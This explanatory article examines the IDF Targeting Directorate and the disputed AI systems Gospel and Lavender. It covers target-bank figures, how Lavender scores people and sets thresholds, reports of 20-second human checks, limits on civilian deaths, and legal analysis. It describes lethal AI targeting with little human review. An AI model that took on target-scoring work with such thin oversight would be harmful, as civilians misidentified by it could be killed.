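# The Israeli military's Targeting Directorate and the dispute over its AI systems, the Gospel and Lavender

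## What is the Targeting Directorate, and why was it created?

The Targeting Directorate is the part of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) that finds and prepares targets for attack. English-language reports also call it the Target Directorate or the Targets Administration. Since late 2023 it has been involved in a dispute over two software systems, the Gospel and Lavender. Two investigations drawing on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* and Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), reported that such software had contributed to mass bombing in Gaza, with little human checking in Lavender's case. The IDF denies this and says both systems are aids to human analysts.

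### A shortage of targets

Militaries keep a target bank, a stock of targets that they prepare before or during a war. In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of known targets while the fighting went on. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, also says the IDF did not have enough targets when hostilities began. Lieutenant General Aviv Kochavi, who became the IDF's chief of staff in January 2019, later said that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. At that rate, five years without a war would produce 250 targets, and some of those would have moved or closed down by the time a war began.

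Kochavi ordered the creation of the directorate when he took office. IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) reports that Major General Tamir Hayman, the head of military intelligence, inaugurated a Targeting Center at the Glilot base that March. The center had already been working for about a month, mainly on Gaza. Although the directorate is named for the General Staff, it is part of military intelligence. It was meant to bring together all the units that look for targets and to find targets faster on every front, using military intelligence's data science and machine learning for the first time. Hayman promised that the targets would improve in quality as well as quantity. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the directorate consists of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data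 on how people and groups move and behave.

The doctrine that best explains the directorate came a year later, in January 2020, when the IDF began to carry out Momentum, Kochavi's multi-year plan for the whole military. *The IDF’s Momentum Plan Aims to Create a New Type of War* (2020), from the BESA Center, a strategic studies institute at Bar-Ilan University, says the plan redefined victory as destroying as many enemy capabilities as possible, in the shortest time and with the fewest casualties, because seizing territory was no longer enough. "Capabilities" covered command posts, rocket launchers, weapons stores, commanders and fighters. Speed mattered because the Israeli economy stops under rocket fire. Gross's *In shakeup, IDF to create new general position to counter Iran* reports that the planners also wanted speed because they thought a long war would look like a defeat whoever won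 on the battlefield.

A plan like this needs a long list of targets on the first day. The length of the list also becomes a measure of readiness, which is important context when IDF officers quote the directorate's output.

### From intelligence to strike

Finding a target only starts the procedure. The IDF (2024) has published its own account of the rules, last updated in October 2026, and air force planners described the middle steps in interviews. Together, these sources give five steps.

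1. Identify. An intelligence analyst examines the sources and determines that an object or a person meets the legal definition of a target: an object that makes an effective contribution to military action, or a person who belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. The Gospel and Lavender come in here.
2. Approve as a target. An authorised intelligence officer reviews the analyst's finding.
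3. Plan. Planners, for air strikes those of the air force, choose the munition, the angle and the timing.
4. Estimate civilian harm. Planners produce a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians they expect the strike to harm. The rules require a separate assessment for each strike, weighed against the military advantage, and forbid approval by category.
5. Decide. An operational commander, who is not the intelligence officer from the earlier steps, decides whether to strike.

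According to the IDF, a commander can approve a target for strike first, but the proportionality assessment and precautions for civilians must be completed before the strike.

An air force unit code-named Nahalat Binyamin plans strikes on high-value targets and estimates the civilian harm. It has more than 100 people, who work in a bunker under the military headquarters in Tel Aviv. Ynetnews' *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes* describes how they time the gaps between bombs to a tenth of a second, ask engineers how likely a building is to collapse, and model how many people would die if the target turned out to be in another room or on another floor. Legal advisers are always present, and sensitive strikes go to the air force commander, the regional commander or the chief of staff. The unit's head, a reserve colonel whom the article calls S., said that the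 air force revised its thresholds for civilian harm more than 100 times during the war, so the number of deaths the military will accept can change from week to week.

The IDF's *Behind the Eliminations of Senior Terror Leaders* (2026) describes a smaller air force cell that plans the killing of senior commanders, with lawyers at hand. The cell's head recalls calling off a strike after the jets had taken off because children were playing football at the site. Both accounts come from the people who run the process and concern some of the most carefully planned strikes of the war, so they are weak evidence about strikes on junior fighters' homes.

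The air force unit Nahalat Binyamin builds strike plans. The "target bank" is the stock of targets, which comes mostly from intelligence. The press often confuses the two, as when the Jerusalem Post calls Nahalat Binyamin itself the "target bank".

### The human bottleneck

In 2021 a senior intelligence officer published *The Human-Machine Team*, a book in English about what slows this procedure down, under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." As Abraham summarises it, the book argues for a machine that could process huge amounts of data fast enough to generate thousands of potential targets during a war. It describes a "human bottleneck" both in locating new targets and in approving them. The officer was then the commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of Israeli military intelligence. The Guardian named him as Yossi Sariel in April 2024, after the book had left an online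 trail to him. He resigned that September over the failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

The two halves of the bottleneck call for different remedies. Software that finds candidates faster helps the analyst who identifies targets, but it lengthens the queue for the officer who approves them. The military must then either add officers or let each one spend less time per target. That officer's review is a safeguard under IDF procedure, but Sariel's phrase implies that it is a delay. His book shows that the head of Israel's largest intelligence unit had thought of human approval as something to speed up, two years before journalists alleged that this had happened. The book was not an order, and it doesn't prove how anyone worked in 2023.

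### The "first AI war"

The directorate's first big test was Operation Guardian of the Walls, eleven days of fighting against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza in May 2021. Israeli officers and newspapers called it the first "AI war". The IDF dates the Gospel's first operational use to that year, and Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, writes that another system, Fire Factory, was first used in combat during the operation.

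Fire Factory, which Bloomberg described in July 2023, starts from targets that people have already approved. It calculates the amount of munitions each needs, ranks the targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An IDF officer told Bloomberg that the work now took minutes instead of hours. Fire Factory belongs to the planning step and does not choose whom or what to attack. Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, classes the IDF's targeting software as decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally decides.

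The directorate's high output of targets did not give the IDF an understanding of Hamas. The IDF believed that the operation had destroyed Hamas's tunnel network from the air, but Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported that by late 2023 Hamas had repaired the bombed tunnels and was moving fighters through them. In November 2022, eleven months before Hamas invaded southern Israel, Kochavi told a conference that the group was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli attacks.

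### What the output figures count

The best-known numbers about the directorate come from Kochavi himself, and they do not agree. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, an interview from 2023, after he had left the post, he said that the directorate generated 100 new targets every day during Guardian of the Walls, against 50 a year in Gaza before, and that the IDF attacked half of the new ones. A hundred a day is 36,500 a year, so the rate had risen 730-fold. Yet in the November 2022 speech, which JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’* reported, he said that a year's worth of targets now took "a month or two, depending on the arena". That is a rise of 6 to 12 times. (The headline kept the month and dropped the two.)

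The larger figure compares wartime with peacetime. In a war, launchers give away their positions when they fire, fighters move and talk, and the military points its sensors at one small territory. The IDF would have found some of the extra targets without machine learning. The higher rate also lasted only eleven days, which at 100 a day makes 1,100 targets, of which the IDF would have attacked about 550. The smaller figure covers several arenas and seems to describe ordinary work between wars.

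These rates can be checked against a Ynetnews report that the directorate entered the war of October 2023 with "several thousand" targets in Gaza. Had it kept adding 100 a day after the 2021 operation, it would have added nearly 90,000. At 6 to 12 times the old Gaza rate, or 300 to 600 a year, it would have added between about 1,400 and 2,800 since its founding. The comparison is crude because targets go stale and drop off the list, but the lower rate comes far closer to the reported total. The 730-fold figure is best read as comparing a short burst in wartime with the usual rate in peacetime.

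Both figures also count a rocket launcher and a fighter's apartment as one target each, and neither includes an error rate. Nor do they separate the software's contribution from that of the reorganisation, since the IDF pooled its target-finding units and assigned hundreds of people to the work at the same time as it introduced machine learning.

### Gaza after October 2023, and Iran

About four weeks into the war, Ynetnews reported that the directorate was producing some 150 targets a day and had tripled its target list. The article gives a total of 12,000 targets, described in the headline as identified and in the text as struck. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because four weeks at 150 a day gives 4,200 new targets, while tripling a list to 12,000 takes 8,000. Targets from other units or repeated strikes on the same place might make up the difference.

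The volume alone also doesn't prove that nobody checked. If 300 people worked twelve-hour shifts, they could spend 24 hours of labour on each of 150 daily targets. This calculation doesn't show how the staff actually divided their time, which witnesses would have to describe.

The article gives an example of how fast the procedure can be. A sensor detected a Hamas squad about to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops, and a jet killed the squad within six minutes. But the directorate was unprepared for the scale of the war, because military intelligence had never simulated a full war against Hamas.

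Iran became the next large task. Israel fought it for twelve days in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026, when the opening attack killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* describes hundreds of intelligence staff in teams, each responsible for one kind of target, such as senior officials, missile stockpiles or regime sites. A military source told the outlet that the number of targets had grown by hundreds of percent in less than a year. The number grew partly because Iran had moved headquarters, weapons and people after the first war and the teams had to find them again, and partly because Israel gave "target" a wider definition in 2026, attacking regime and internal security sites that had not interested it in 2025. In wartime the teams regroup as a "Target Center", which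 updates the list during the fighting. In the first days of the 2026 war, the IDF struck dozens of targets that had not been on the list before the war.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Intelligence Chief Shlomi Binder's crusade to block Iran from getting nukes* counts around 4,000 Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and around 18,000 in 2026, and credits military intelligence with the information behind well over 90% of them. The air force now relies on a planning system called Loham, which links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions and fuel and first went into operation in June 2025. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, which describes Loham, also reports a pace of more than 15,000 targets in 15 days. It does not specify whether that count includes American strikes. If it does not, Israel would have carried out most of its 2026 strikes in about two weeks. Neither Ynetnews account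 of the Iran campaign mentions the Gospel or Lavender.

Military intelligence enlarged the target bank again in July 2026, about three months after the fighting ended, while the IDF prepared for an Iranian attack, according to Walla's *הימים הקרובים יהיו קריטיים* ("The coming days will be critical", 2026).

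## What do the Gospel and Lavender do, and which claims about them are disputed?

The Gospel suggests buildings and other physical objects that the IDF might attack, and Lavender links people in Gaza to armed groups. The IDF and its critics agree on this but disagree about how much work people do between the software's output and the strike. Most public knowledge of both systems goes back to one Israeli journalist, Yuval Abraham, who wrote the reports of November 2023 and April 2024 for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He later co-directed the film *NAZA* (2026). Almost all his military sources are anonymous.

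### The Gospel

For the 2023 report, +972 Magazine spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One said that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) processes more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could, and recommends in real time which sites to bomb. These include the homes of people the IDF suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A former officer said that a person looks at every target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. A source from the Targeting Directorate said that staff worked from a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

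In its June 2024 account, the IDF says the Gospel merges separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should research. It says the analyst must then independently examine the basis for each suggestion before the usual approvals. In both versions, software suggests a building and a person reviews it. The versions differ on how thorough that review is, and a description of the software cannot settle the dispute.

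On 2 November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", while promising minimal damage to non-combatants. Seven months later the IDF wrote that its tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". The two statements are compatible if "targets" in 2023 meant suggestions that still needed approval. But after the press reports, the IDF shifted from advertising speed to stressing precision and human judgement.

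Noah Sylvia of RUSI initially doubted that the Gospel could do what the press described. In RUSI's first commentary, he argued that the software would have to accept many kinds of data, weigh the reliability of each item and write a usable target file, perhaps with an estimate of civilian deaths. He thought it more likely that the software flagged patterns and that people built the targets. He partly changed his mind after the Lavender report. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that the large number of targets suggested that people were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analysing, each one. He added that nobody could fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

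By 10 November 2023 the IDF had attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, whereas in earlier wars it had run out of targets when attacking 100 to 200 a day. This increase is limited evidence of the software's effect, because the IDF was also attacking more kinds of things, which would lengthen the list of targets even without the software. In the first five days, 1,329 of 2,687 targets were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings.

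### Lavender

Lavender came out of a similar change in policy. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the IDF bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and that an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October 2023 it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked.

Six intelligence officers who served in the war told Abraham that the IDF filled the gap with Lavender, which draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Four of the six said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior operatives. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which published the same testimony, reports that Unit 8200 developed the system.

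The method is standard in machine learning, and an Israeli officer had described it publicly. "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023 about a system for finding "dangerous people". His team feeds it data about known Hamas members. The software learns which features they share, then rates other Palestinians by how closely they match. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Useful features, according to Sariel's book, include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. None of these alone proves that someone is a militant, and many civilians move house and change phones during a war.

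Yoav said that the system had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021, and insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". In April 2024, however, the IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is "simply a database". Yoav's lecture is hard to reconcile with that statement. Abraham does not quote him using the name Lavender, so the lecture may concern another program, but the IDF's denial covered any such system.

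A classifier's scores also depend on who is counted as a known member in its training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and applied it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the training examples include civil defence workers, the software will give high scores to people who communicate like them. Other officers recalled that Lavender had flagged police, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the most common mistake occurred when a Hamas member had passed on a phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

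### How the threshold changes the list

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a set of scores into a list. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Gaza has 30,000 fighters. At a high cut-off, the software marks 24,000 of them and 2,700 other people, so 10% of the 26,700 names are wrong. At a lower cut-off, it marks 27,000 fighters and 10,000 others, so 27% of the 37,000 names are wrong. Lowering the cut-off tends to add civilians faster than fighters because fighters make up little more than 1% of the population.

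B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, while superiors shouted at them for more. The figure of 37,000 was a peak. He said that when the IDF defined "operative" more broadly, the system began to return civil defence workers and police officers.

The Guardian cites prewar American and Israeli estimates that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000, a list of 37,000 would include 7,000 other people, or 19% of the list. Some of those would be fighters from Islamic Jihad, which Lavender also covers, and the estimates are rough.

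Lavender's better-known error rate, 10%, comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% of them correct, and the IDF then approved its sweeping use. The sample was large enough, since even 300 names would give a margin of error of three or four percentage points, but the result holds only for the threshold and definition in use that week. Abraham also describes the check as testing for affiliation with Hamas, which is a wider group than its military wing. The error rate on later, longer lists could well have been higher than 10%.

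The sources said that after that approval, officers no longer had to examine why Lavender had chosen someone. They only had to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The widely quoted "20 seconds" is B.'s estimate of how long he spent on each name. He also said that permission to bomb remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

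The best outside evidence on Lavender is a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. It describes Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, and does not mention scores. That is closer to the IDF's account than to Abraham's. Yet three officers said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. In other units, officers wanted to hear the person talk about his role in the military wing. The IDF replied that relying on a listing alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, so some may also have spoken to Abraham.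 Still, the simplest reading is that some units, but not all, followed the practice he described.

### Where's Daddy? and strikes on homes

The IDF used other programs to time its strikes. Its surveillance could link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house, and a program called Where's Daddy? alerted a targeting officer when a marked person entered that house. According to Abraham's sources, officers first loaded several thousand names into it, including Hamas's special forces and everyone who had entered Israel on 7 October, and within weeks were loading everyone Lavender had marked. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

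The sources said the IDF attacked people at home because intelligence could find them there most easily. Three of them said it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones, so a strike on one man usually brought the house down on everyone inside, sometimes after he had already left.

The IDF rejects "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes" and says that most of its munitions were precision-guided. Where's Daddy? does not appear in the IDF's June 2024 account of its tools. Kingsley's team describes a similar method without naming it. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's address and flagged calls when the two matched, and Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened in. Abraham's sources reported less human checking. Kingsley's team also found that hours often passed between the last check and the bombing. In one November 2023 strike,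 the gap was seven hours, and the bomb killed two women after the target had left.

### The limits on civilian deaths

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the IDF allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. On several occasions it authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill a battalion or brigade commander. B. remembered the limit for junior militants falling to five after the first week and then rising again. B. said the limit of five made attacks "really difficult" because whole families were at home.

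The corroboration is much stronger for claims about how many civilians a strike could endanger, because Kingsley's team reviewed military records and verified the orders with officers who knew about them. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit had rarely reached 10. On 5 November the high command tightened the rule: if a low-ranking fighter was not about to attack Israeli soldiers, officers now needed special permission for any strike that put more than 10 civilians at risk. Four officers also confirmed that commanders had occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them said the targets included Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that the attack on him killed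 at least 125 other people.

These limits apply to an estimate that was often poor. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If four-fifths of a neighbourhood had left, the method would put about three people in a house that had held 16 before the war. The IDF hit one such house in Gaza City in November 2023 while aiming at a tunnel. The house held 52 people because displaced relatives had moved in, and survivors counted at least 42 dead. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the IDF's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

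### NAZA

The film *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that over three years they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on rooftops in Tel Aviv at night. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that one of the soldiers speaks of "mass killing on an industrial scale". The directors had already published some of the testimony in their earlier reports, so the 24 are not a separate group of witnesses confirming the earlier accounts.

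According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the Guardian says it checked the testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations into individual strikes and other confidential sources. The Israeli newspaper Maariv adds that the Guardian cites more than 100 sources. The checking is serious, but the Guardian also produced the film, so it was vouching for its own work. Outsiders cannot repeat checks that rely on confidential material.

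The directors conclude that "the killing itself was the point", which goes further than their evidence about the targeting systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that calculating civilian harm does not prove a desire to cause it, and that Abraham's own 2024 report shows strikes depending on the calculation. B.'s complaint about the limit of five supports this objection, because a limit that stops attacks is a real constraint. However, sources in the 2023 report said that the IDF bombed power targets mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The testimony about junior militants is better evidence that the IDF accepted a very large number of civilian deaths than that it sought them.

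### The IDF's replies

The IDF first responded on 11 September 2026, without having seen the film. It said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served, that junior soldiers could not know national strategy, and that only people select and approve strikes. *‘It hurts because it comes from within’* (Eichner, 2026) reports that five days later government agencies were still preparing rebuttals without a copy of the film.

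The IDF replied more fully on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) lists seven points from the reply. Several concern what "binding directives" require, and these could be true even if officers ignored the directives.

The IDF repeated that Lavender is a database for analysts and does not contain a list of approved targets. Three of the officers who spoke to Kingsley said some units used it as such a list.

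It said that AI has never independently selected a target and that people carry out every step, from identifying a target to deciding on the strike. Most of what Abraham's sources describe is compatible with this, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still formally approved it.

The IDF also denied that its directives ever gave automatic authorisation to risk a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The order of 7 October limited how many civilians a mid-ranking officer could approve putting at risk, but on paper that officer still had to judge each case. According to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the IDF does not intend an acceptable number to lead to automatic approval. But one of Abraham's sources, an officer in a target operations room, said that in practice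 "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The limit is well established, and the dispute is about whether officers weighed proportionality at all when a strike fell within it.

The IDF says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike that it expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". Kingsley's team reported that an order issued by the high command on 8 October 2023 capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. The high command removed the cap two days later. This daily total may have been mistaken for a single-strike figure, though nobody has shown that it was. The IDF's denial does not address the better-supported claim that some strikes each endangered more than 100 civilians.

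The remaining points were that IDF directives distinguish between fighters and civilians, that an evacuation warning does not permit strikes that disregard people who stay, and that the IDF has reviewed hundreds of incidents. But 11 officers told Kingsley's team that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed.

The IDF's broadest objection is that intelligence staff saw only the early stages and guessed at the rest. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This is a good reason to discount what an analyst says about legal advice or the high command's motives, but a weak one to discount what officers say about their own work, such as how long they spent on a name or when they lowered a threshold. The Guardian also says some of the 24 took part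 in the final approval of strikes. In *The Real "NAZA"*, written for the media-watch group HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the film of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president and making unsupported claims about the International Criminal Court. Those criticisms bear on the film's reliability but do not concern the targeting systems.

| Subject | Both sides accept | Disputed | The IDF has not released |
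|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | It combines intelligence and suggests physical objects to analysts | How thoroughly analysts examined the suggestions | How often officers overrode them |
| Lavender | It connects intelligence about suspected members of armed groups | Whether it scores people, and whether a listing was enough for a strike | Training data, thresholds and test results |
| Strikes on homes | The IDF treats every member of Hamas's military wing as a lawful target | Whether it preferred to attack junior members at home | How often the intended target was there |
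| Civilian limits | The IDF estimates civilian deaths before strikes and changed its rules after 7 October 2023 | Whether a fixed number replaced judgement of each case | Civilian and combatant deaths in the strikes at issue |

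## Did human approval amount to control, and was this use lawful?

Both sides say a person approved each target before the IDF attacked it. That approval amounts to control only if the person has enough time and information to notice a mistake, and the freedom to reject the target. Diplomats and campaigners call this "meaningful human control". The evidence suggests that some Israeli officers had it and others, especially early in the war, did not. Where the checks were as limited as the sources describe, the resulting strikes probably broke the law of war, whatever the IDF's written procedures required.

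### What a 20-second check can catch

If Abraham's sources are right that Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it marked about 3,700 people wrongly. At the 20 seconds per name they reported, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, which 17 or 18 officers could finish in one twelve-hour shift.

These numbers are uncertain because the 10% comes from one early sample and the 20 seconds from one officer. The IDF also did not strike everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake.

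The IDF also had enough staff for longer checks. According to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" in the early days of the war. If they had worked on nothing else for twelve hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in a little over ten days. They also had to check the Gospel's suggestions, but that extra work would be a better reason for taking more days than for spending only 20 seconds on each name.

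What officers checked matters more than how long they took. Listening for a man's voice would reveal that a phone had passed to a woman, but not that it had passed to a brother or son, or that the software had mistaken a policeman for a fighter. The check would probably miss most of the 3,700 errors.

The 10% error rate covers only people on the list, so it can't show how many fighters Lavender missed. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, the software had found 33,300 members of armed groups. It missed 1,700 if those groups had 35,000 members in all, and 16,700 if they had 50,000, with the same 10% error rate in both cases. To estimate how many it missed, the IDF would also have to investigate a sample of people with low scores. The 3,700 people wrongly listed would be less than 0.2% of Gaza's civilian population, so an official could truthfully call the software more than 99.8% accurate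 on civilians even though one in ten names on its list was wrong.

The US National Security Agency had a similar problem with error rates in Pakistan. Its SKYNET programme, which The Intercept revealed in 2015 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, searched the phone records of about 55 million people for al-Qaeda couriers. One slide gave a false alarm rate of 0.18% at a setting that missed half the couriers, which across 55 million people is about 99,000 false alarms. The software gave its highest score to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved meeting militants. No public evidence shows that the United States killed anyone on a SKYNET score alone, though it did attack unidentified people in "signature strikes" because they behaved like militants. Lavender, by contrast, starts from an identified person, which makes a serious check easier.

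### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

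That pattern fits a soldier's account in the Post's investigation that poorly trained colleagues had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. But the experiment tested members of the public with no lives at stake, so it is only indirect evidence about intelligence officers.

Automation bias may also be the wrong explanation for much of what Abraham's sources described. An officer who quickly accepts a name is following instructions if his superiors have approved the list and are demanding more targets. Training that could reduce automation bias would do little about those instructions.

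### The dispute inside the IDF

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and found that senior officers had been arguing about them for years. Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. For people Lavender had flagged, the rule was two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people said the IDF cut this to one at the start of the war. Another said, as Abraham's sources had, that at times officers only had to confirm the target was male.

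The same investigation reports that checking a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Even the lower figure is nine times B.'s 20 seconds. The range supports the New York Times's finding that practice differed between units.

The intelligence reports that senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who doesn't know that a name came from software has no reason to ask about the software's error rate. An analyst could click through to the underlying data, but one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew which findings came from an algorithm.

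An internal audit also found that some of the Arabic-language software processed slang incorrectly. Hamas operatives used *batikh*, "watermelon", as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Meanwhile, Unit 8200 was cutting Arabic specialists, the people best placed to notice such errors. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit.

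The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm, but it has published no figures to test this. Some of the critics are former commanders who blame the failure to foresee 7 October on Sariel's enthusiasm for AI, and they may hold grudges. The claim that the corroboration rule changed is harder to dismiss, because it is specific, two people made it, and the IDF could refute it with a document.

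### Distinction

Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the targeting rules most fully, but its main duties also bind Israel as customary law. One of these duties, distinction, requires attackers to direct strikes only at military targets and, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian. The law sets no percentage for how sure they must be.

Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender reverses that presumption. A person becomes a suspect by resembling known militants, even if the resemblance comes from lawful behaviour.

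In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their study of Lavender, international law researcher Woodcock and computer scientist Rehak describe a score for "membership in or closeness to militant groups" and a threshold above which everyone becomes a target. They conclude that Lavender's use leads to systematic violations. Closeness to a militant is not a legal ground for killing anyone, and whoever sets a threshold accepts some errors in advance. But their conclusion depends on officers having treated the threshold as decisive. The IDF denies that they did, and it seems to have been true only in some units.

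Human Rights Watch concluded that if Israeli forces acted on the software's output without sufficient scrutiny and civilians were harmed, the forces violated the laws of war and the attacks could amount to war crimes. It could not document when and where the IDF used the tools.

The IDF's procedures set much the same standard, so an officer who relied on a Lavender listing alone would have broken them. The legal dispute over distinction is therefore mostly about the facts.

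A second automated check would not necessarily help. The soldier who spoke to the Post said his colleagues obtained photographs of people in their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed these people were still active. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting*, which summarises a legal report, explains that facial recognition may verify who a person is but can't determine whether the law permits an attack on him.

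### Proportionality

An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law allows strikes on fighters at home, but the attacker must still make this comparison. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel can make the comparison, because it requires a judgement about the military advantage of killing a particular fighter.

A numerical limit on civilian deaths is not illegal in itself. RUSI's Noah Sylvia points out that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", above which a strike needed approval from higher up. Such a limit determines who may approve a strike, but it becomes unlawful in practice if officers treat every strike below it as already justified. Killing 15 civilians might be defensible when the target is a commander directing an attack but not when he is a new recruit, and a lawful procedure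 must be able to distinguish the two cases.

The high limits on civilian deaths in strikes on junior fighters are the hardest part of the IDF's conduct to defend, because killing these fighters brought the smallest military advantage. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 had been one civilian for a high-level militant.

### Precautions

Attackers must by law do everything feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm, and what is feasible depends on the situation. Troops under fire may have only seconds to decide, but an officer planning to bomb a junior militant in his home can usually wait, make another call or choose another night, so the officer must do more.

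Some of the IDF's shortcuts are hard to reconcile with this duty. The soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. If phone signals suggested that 25% or fewer of a district's residents remained, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The estimate did not account for flat batteries or children without phones. The soldier said that without the software the military might have phoned residents to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

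In May 2024, Human Rights Watch examined the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website and found population figures for each sector, apparently posted by mistake, that matched a ten-year-old census. These figures may be the data behind such estimates, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the IDF used them.

### The defence from later review

Israel's defenders reply that critics focus on the first step of a long procedure. Mimran and a fellow Israeli academic, Dahan, call the tools "very preliminary". They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room" and sometimes send them back. If that happened consistently, a hasty check by a junior analyst would matter much less.

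Elliott, a war crimes researcher, doubts in *Expedient or Reckless* that lawyers could have reviewed every target in October 2023. The IDF announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have left each of them about 17 minutes per target, though some of the targets had passed review before the war.

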